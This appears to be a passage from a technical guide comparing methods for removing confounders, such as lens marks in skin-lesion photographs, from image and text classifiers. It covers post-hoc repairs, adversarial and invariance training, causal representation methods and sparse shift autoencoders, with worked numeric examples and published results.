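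A second version, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty instead of editing its activations. The penalty is the square of how much the output changes with a small step along v. For a logit w₁a + w₂c with v = (0, 1), the penalty is proportional to w₂², so training shrinks w₂, the weight on the lens mark.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) corrects a classifier without needing a direction. It uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier was responding to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label. Most of these added pictures show rare combinations, such as a benign lesion with a lens mark.

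### How the repairs compare when data is scarce

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of these methods under difficult conditions. Apart from the follicle images, each dataset had 800 training images, and the rarest combinations of class and confounder had 8 each. In the symmetric versions, the confounder matched the class 98% of the time. In the asymmetric versions, it was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and confounder. Group DRO fine-tunes the whole network, giving extra weight to the combinations on which the network does worst.

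| Task and confounder | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background (symmetric) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark (symmetric) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender (symmetric) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast cancer; hospital (symmetric) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
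| Breast cancer; hospital (asymmetric) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine datasets in the full comparison, but it had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender used this network in place of a human expert, who might find some of the generated tissue images hard to judge. CFKD was also the most resource-intensive method. It failed on the asymmetric cancer data, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% for reasons they couldn't identify.

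DFR's poor results are probably due more to the conditions than to the method. It had to reuse 32 training images, 8 from each group, and the networks already classified most of them correctly. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, some of which the network still got wrong, and it came a close second.

The other methods also depended on good labels for the confounder. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from grouping heat maps, as in the horse example. For gender, they found no usable groups. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's accuracy fell from 79.8% with the true labels to 68.8% with these labels, which is worse than the unrepaired model's accuracy.

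### Ablating features that a person judges irrelevant

If nobody has labelled the confounder, an auditor can ask a person to identify it among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The auditor ranks the features by their effect on the classifier's output and shows the person the images or texts that activate each top-ranked feature. The auditor then zeroes the features that the person judges irrelevant and, if necessary, retrains the last layer.

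The person can only judge the features the autoencoder provides, and the confounder may not have its own feature. When pigment and lens mark are both present, with activations (1, 1), representing them as two features takes coefficients that add up to 2, while a single combined feature takes a coefficient of only 1.41. A sparsity penalty therefore favors a combined feature if the two often occur together, and ablating that feature would remove the pigment along with the lens mark. A person looking at its top images would see suspicious lesions with lens marks and could reasonably name the feature after either one.

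The name of any feature marked for ablation should also pass the tests described earlier, since a feature that seems to detect rulers might respond to straight edges in general. Removing a few clearly identified features may have little effect if other features carry the same information, as with the patch neurons in the ISIC experiment.

With labels, an autoencoder can learn to separate the features directly. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear autoencoder to split a frozen network's representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. They repeated examples from the rare groups so that bird and background were uncorrelated, and penalised any dependence between the bird and background parts.

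On ResNet-50, a classifier that used only the bird part raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.2% to 78.7%. Keeping only that part's 20 highest-variance directions raised it to 81.7%. A linear classifier trained on the original representation, using data with balanced backgrounds, reached 82.9%, so an auditor who has enough balanced data may not need the autoencoder.

### Choosing a repair and checking it

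| Repair | Labels needed | Main cost in accuracy | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP or LEACE on all the data | Confounder | Damages the core feature if the two are correlated | Probe for the confounder on balanced data |
| Erasure within each class | Class and confounder together | Small in the X-ray test, but rare combinations make it imprecise | Linear and nonlinear probes within each class, on new data |
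| Last-layer retraining | Class and confounder for a small balanced set | Loses whatever the confounder contributed while the correlation held | Accuracy in every group |
| Counterfactual adjustment | Both for fitting, and the confounder for every new case | The same loss while the correlation holds | Test whether predictions still depend on the confounder within each class |
| P-ClArC or RR-ClArC | Both, including examples with and without the artefact in one class | Loses any core information that lies along the same direction | Add and remove the artefact and record the logit |
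| CFKD | Class, and a judgement on each altered image | Unpredictable if the generated images are poor | Accuracy in every group, with real images |
| Ablation of judged features | A person's judgement of each feature | Loses any core information in those features | Accuracy in every group, and probes for the confounder |

Checking accuracy in every group requires confounder labels on the test data, even if the repair was fitted without them, and enough examples in each group. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of the rarest groups. A classifier that is right half the time in such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. If 20 settings were all this accurate and their errors were independent, at least one would almost certainly look perfect. In one experiment on hair colour, validation accuracy was highest with P-ClArC applied after the first layer, but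 test accuracy was highest at layer 6. Even with 50 images in a group, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

The check also has to be repeated after any further training. *LEACE* reports an experiment on predicting people's professions from short biographies after erasing gender from BERT's last layer. The erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the typical gap between men and women in the share of correctly identified professionals from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158.

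## Training a model so that core and confounded features separate

Repairs made after training are limited by the representation the model has already learned. If pigment and lens mark share neurons, removing one damages the other. Researchers have therefore tried adding terms to the training objective that are meant to keep core and confounded features separate during training. Each term relies on an assumption about how the data arose, and can make things worse if that assumption is false.

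### Hiding the confounder from an adversary

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict the confounder from the representation. With an encoder φ, a classifier f for the label y and an adversary g for the confounder c, the objective is

min over φ and f, max over g: E[loss(f(φ(x)), y)] − λ E[loss(g(φ(x)), c)]

Training adjusts the adversary to lower its own loss, and adjusts the encoder to raise the adversary's loss while keeping the diagnosis accurate. The constant λ sets the balance between the encoder's two objectives. Training requires the confounder's value for every photograph, but the finished model doesn't need it.

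If the encoder succeeds completely, the representation is independent of the lens mark, and so is any diagnosis based on it. This can limit accuracy when the mark correlates with the disease. Suppose the pigment a determines the diagnosis and agrees with the mark in 90% of 1,000 photographs, so that 450 of the 500 marked photographs show melanoma, but only 50 of the 500 unmarked ones do. A model whose diagnosis is independent of the mark must flag the same share of both groups. If it flags half of each, it can correctly diagnose at most 300 of the marked photographs (250 melanomas flagged and 50 benign lesions cleared) and 300 of the unmarked ones. Its accuracy is then at most 60%, and flagging a different share would not raise that limit. A model that used only the pigment would score 100%.

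The objective assumes that the label and confounder are independent in the training data, which is rarely true of a confounder worth removing. Giving the adversary the diagnosis as an input solves this problem, just as erasing within each diagnosis did. The adversary then has to detect the mark among lesions with the same diagnosis, where pigment doesn't help. This version needs enough unmarked melanomas and marked benign lesions.

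As with erasure, a different probe trained afterwards may still find the mark.

### Keeping what holds in every environment

Invariance methods don't need the confounder's value. They need to know which environment each example came from, such as the hospital, and they look for a representation on which one classifier is the best choice everywhere. A well-known version, invariant risk minimisation, is

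min over φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘φ) in every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and w is the classifier on top of the representation.

Suppose pigment matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases at two equally large hospitals, while the lens mark matches it in 95% of cases at one and 85% at the other. A network trained on the pooled photographs would rely mostly on the mark, which matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases overall. At a new hospital where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis, the network's accuracy would fall to about 50%. The invariance constraint excludes the mark because the probability of melanoma in a marked photograph differs between the two hospitals, but it allows pigment, which is equally reliable at both.

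The mark would also pass if it were 95% reliable at both hospitals. The constraint can also reject a core feature. In the invented clinics from earlier, 40% of the specialist's patients and 5% of the general practice's have melanoma. Suppose suspicious pigment appears in 80% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions at both places. Among lesions with suspicious pigment, 73% are melanomas at the specialist clinic and 17% at the general practice. Because these probabilities differ, the constraint rejects pigment even though the disease affects the skin in the same way everywhere. Resampling the photographs until both clinics have the same melanoma rate would fix this.

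In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) test ordinary training on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts their class. The model scored over 95% when the test digits had the same link between colour and class, but much less when they didn't. To correct for this, they divide each example's loss by π, the probability of its core feature given its confounded one.

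In the 1,000 photographs, π is 0.9 where pigment and mark agree and 0.1 where they disagree. The 900 photographs where they agree get a weight of 1.11 each and the other 100 get a weight of 10, so each group counts for 1,000 in total and the new objective amounts to balancing the data. Qin and colleagues estimate π without confounder labels, using Fourier transforms and clustering. The weights are right only if the clusters follow the confounded feature, and a faint lens mark might not form a cluster.

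### Features that are necessary and sufficient

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, try to manage with a single dataset and no labels except the target. They build on two quantities from Pearl's work on causation:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a feature would produce the label, in a picture that has neither.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature would remove the label, in a picture that has both.

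Grass isn't sufficient for the label "dog", because adding grass to a picture without a dog doesn't turn it into a picture of a dog. The feature "a dog's face and four legs" isn't necessary for the label, because a dog with three legs is still a dog.

Data can't reveal the exact probability that a feature z is both necessary and sufficient (PNS), but there is a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(y | do(z)) − P(y | do(not z))

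For the lens mark in the invented clinics, both terms are 22.5%, so the bound is zero. The plain difference in melanoma rates between marked and unmarked photographs was 25 percentage points.

Their method, CAUSAL-REP, chooses the representation f that maximises

Σⱼ log PNSⱼ + λR

where PNSⱼ is the lower bound for dimension j with the other dimensions held fixed, and R penalises representations for which the bound can't be estimated. To estimate it, the method fits a model of the pictures, such as a variational autoencoder, and treats its latent variables as the common cause of all the pixels. It then compares pictures with the same common cause. This works under three conditions:

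1. The picture determines the common cause.
2. Every value of the feature can occur with every value of the common cause.
3. The pixels that the feature depends on can take every combination of values.

If pigment and mark always agree, the common cause determines both, which violates the second condition. Wang and Jordan show that CAUSAL-REP then captures neither feature. That seems better than choosing arbitrarily, as an ordinary network could. It might learn 2a, 2c or 5a − 3c, which are identical on such data but very different when a and c differ.

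On red and green digits, CAUSAL-REP predicted changed test data better than an ordinary network when the correlation between colour and label in training exceeded 0.5, and its accuracy stayed close to the best possible. The comparison didn't include a network trained on digits with balanced colours.

The method also assumes that people assigned the labels by looking at the pictures, so that the pixels cause the label. This is reasonable for dogs but not for melanomas confirmed by biopsy, where the disease causes the pigment. Painting dark pigment onto a photograph wouldn't change the biopsy result, so the true bound would be zero for the pigment as well as the lens mark.

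### Using the label as an instrument

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from a picture and then predicts the label from those concepts. The concept labels can themselves be confounded. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) studied a collection of bird photographs with 200 species and 312 concepts. An annotator recorded one pelagic cormorant as definitely having a green back, apparently because of the image's colour and reflections. The light affected both the picture and the concept label, so a network trained on such labels could learn to detect the light.

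Their causal graph has a species y, a true concept d, a recorded concept c, a picture x and an unobserved confounder u:

- y → d → x
- d → c
- u → c and u → x
- y → x, for anything about the species that the listed concepts leave out

The recorded concept is the true one plus a disturbance, c = d + h(u). Economists often handle this kind of problem with an instrument, a variable that affects the quantity of interest but is independent of the confounder. Here the species is the instrument, and the procedure has two stages:

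1. Predict each recorded concept from the species alone, d̂(y) = E[c | y]. This is simply the average score for that species. If u is independent of the species, it adds the same constant to every average.
2. Train a network to predict d̂ from the picture, in place of the recorded concept.

A classifier then learns to predict the species from the predicted concepts, as in any bottleneck model.

Pelagic cormorants averaged 0.12 for having a green back, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new model gave the misjudged bird 0.11, whereas the annotator had given it 1. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of pictures, up from 39.5%. Part of this gain may come from the new concept targets depending only on the species, since learning to predict them is partly learning to recognise species.

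Averaging scores within each class gives every bird of a species the same targets, so the targets lose any real difference between males and females. The method also fails when there are only two classes, such as melanoma and benign lesions. Each concept's average score then takes just two values, so the targets for blue-whitish veil and vascular structures would be identical after rescaling.

More seriously for an audit, the method requires u to be independent of the label, and a confounder of the target isn't. Suppose pigment determines the diagnosis, and annotators who see a lens mark score the pigment as a + 0.5c. The average scores for the two diagnoses are then +1.4 and −1.4, and the mark contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the size of each, so the first stage keeps the bias. The method suits disturbances that affect every class equally, such as lighting, but not the lens mark.

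### Concept layers with separable effects

A model can predict a concept accurately without that concept affecting its output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, which is meant to prevent this. Its training objective comes from mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the intermediate variables that transmit it.

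CCW-Net puts new layers on top of a frozen network. A concept encoder turns the network's activations into one vector Mⱼ for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how the concept appears. An attention layer h then computes the output from these vectors alone, and a vector of length zero adds nothing to the sum it computes.

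After a warm-up on the task and the concept labels, training adds four losses. In the table, h(0) is the output with every concept at zero, Δⱼ is the change from switching on concept j alone, Y is the expert's output, and β is one divided by the number of concepts present.

| Loss | Formula | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Σ over absent j: ‖h(M with j switched on) − h(M)‖² | Absent concepts have no effect |
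| Sufficiency | ‖h(0) + Σ over present j: Δⱼ − Y‖² | Present concepts reproduce the expert's output |
| Independence | ‖h(M) − h(0) − Σ over all j: Δⱼ‖² | Contributions add up |
| Presence | Σ over present j: max(0, β‖h(M) − h(0)‖ − ‖Δⱼ‖)² | No present concept is idle |

The necessity loss switches on an absent concept by sampling a vector from a separate model of the vectors that concept has when present.

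The necessity loss makes sense for concepts that exclude each other. An aircraft can't climb and dive at once, so the model doesn't need to respond correctly to both together. But if two concepts can occur together and the right output is their sum, switching on the absent one should change the output, and the loss would penalise the model for this correct change.

Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on an aircraft that follows another, a car-racing game and the bird photographs. The table shows the share of the concepts' effect on the output that came from concepts labelled as present. The older model is an earlier wrapper called CW-Net for the two control tasks and a concept bottleneck model for the birds.

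| Task | CCW-Net with the four losses | CCW-Net without them | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Car racing | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Birds | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the architecture, not the losses. But in car racing it also increased the squared error, from 0.0015 for CW-Net to 0.042 for CCW-Net, although both could complete the task. A version with longer concept vectors cut the error to 0.0025, but its share was only 75.3%.

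The aircraft scores are weaker evidence of separation than they look. The measure compares similar situations in which one concept changes, such as from climb to dive, and records how much the output is moved by concepts whose labels stay the same. A concept absent from both situations shouldn't move the output. But if the vector for "lead pursuit" moves the output when a climb becomes a dive, that vector probably carries information about climbing, and the movement improves the model's score.

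In a further test, the researchers added a placebo concept to the aircraft task. It should have carried none of the effect, but it carried 98.2% without the four losses and still carried 28.2% with them. In another test, putting errors into 10% of the concept labels lowered the share for present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

CCW-Net needs labels for all the important concepts, and its causal claims cover only how those concepts affect its output. If the lens mark is one of the labeled concepts, a perfectly trained CCW-Net would correctly attribute part of the diagnosis to the mark and would keep using it.

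### When data can reveal the latent causes

A method that could discover pigment and lens mark without any labels would be convenient. A representation is identifiable if enough data would determine it except for differences that don't matter, usually the order and scale of the features. Pigment can be feature 7 in unfamiliar units, for example, as long as feature 7 isn't a blend of pigment and mark.

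In general, this is impossible without further structure, as proofs cited in the position paper by Joshi and colleagues show. A simple case shows why. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent causes, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

- t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
- t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The variables t₁ and t₂ are also independent and standard normal. They could have produced any data that s₁ and s₂ could have produced, so more data won't help distinguish the two pairs.

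An intervention on s₁ alone is enough to distinguish the two pairs, because it changes both t₁ and t₂ but leaves s₂ unchanged. A second environment can also help. If the variance of s₁ is 4 there and nothing else changes, t₁ and t₂ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, while s₁ and s₂ remain independent. Someone who knows that the causes are independent can therefore reject the rotated pair.

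Paired examples are another source of structure. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, take pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts and train on δ, the difference between their activations. This removes whatever the two texts share. With an encoder r and a decoder q, the objective is

min E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², with the average number of non-zero entries in r(δ) at most β

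They prove that this recovers the changes in the concepts up to order and scale if β equals the true average number of changes and four conditions hold. The model must encode concepts linearly, the directions of the varying concepts must be linearly independent, and the changes must vary continuously in size. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together change all the others.

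Suppose a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third change only topic, and a third change both. Separate features for sentiment and topic need 1, 1 and 2 non-zero entries respectively, an average of 1.33. If either feature mixes the two concepts, the average is at least 1.67, so the limit on non-zero entries rules out mixtures. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, separate and mixed features all need two entries, so the limit doesn't favour the separate ones. The autoencoder then can't be relied on to return a feature for sentiment or topic alone, and steering a model along the supposed sentiment feature might also change the topic.

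The condition that changes are continuous also matters. If pigment and mark are yes-or-no features and the 1,000 photographs are paired at random, about 41% of pairs differ in both, 9% only in pigment and 9% only in the mark. Separate features then need an average of 1.00 non-zero entries per pair. A merged feature for "suspicious pigment with a lens mark", plus one for the mark, needs only 0.69, so the sparsest solution merges them. On photographs in which pigment and mark agree half the time, the merged version needs 1.13 entries, so separate features are sparser.

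Tests on Gemma-2-2B measured how closely the learned features correlated with the true concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. For word pairs with two correlated concepts, the new autoencoder scored 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.58 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But on all four real text datasets, probes trained with concept labels scored higher than the new autoencoder, slightly on truthfulness (0.78 against 0.76) and by a lot on sycophancy (1.00 against 0.71), so the method is most useful when labels are unavailable.

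### Changing the data or changing the objective

Special training objectives often do little better than simple baselines trained on good data. A linear classifier trained on balanced backgrounds slightly outperformed the autoencoder that Darbinyan and colleagues trained to separate bird from background. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, last-layer retraining outperformed Group DRO on the ovarian follicle data and roughly matched it on the asymmetric cancer data, but Group DRO did clearly better on the symmetric cancer data.

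The main argument for changing the data is that an objective can't supply missing information. Reweighting shows this well. If n₁ photographs have pigment and mark in agreement and n₂ have them in disagreement, giving both groups equal total weight makes an average about as precise as one over

4 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

equally weighted photographs. For 900 and 100, that is 360. Adding 100 ordinary photographs, of which 90 agree, raises it to 396. Adding 100 photographs in which pigment and mark disagree raises it to 655. A clinic that can photograph a few dozen benign lesions through the lens attachment, and as many melanomas without it, will probably gain more from doing so than from a new loss function.

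Changing the objective makes the most sense when nobody can collect such photographs, because the disease is rare or the records are old. Invariance training is fairly easy to try, since most records name the hospital. Its assumptions are hard to check using only the training hospitals, so at least one hospital should be held out to test the result.
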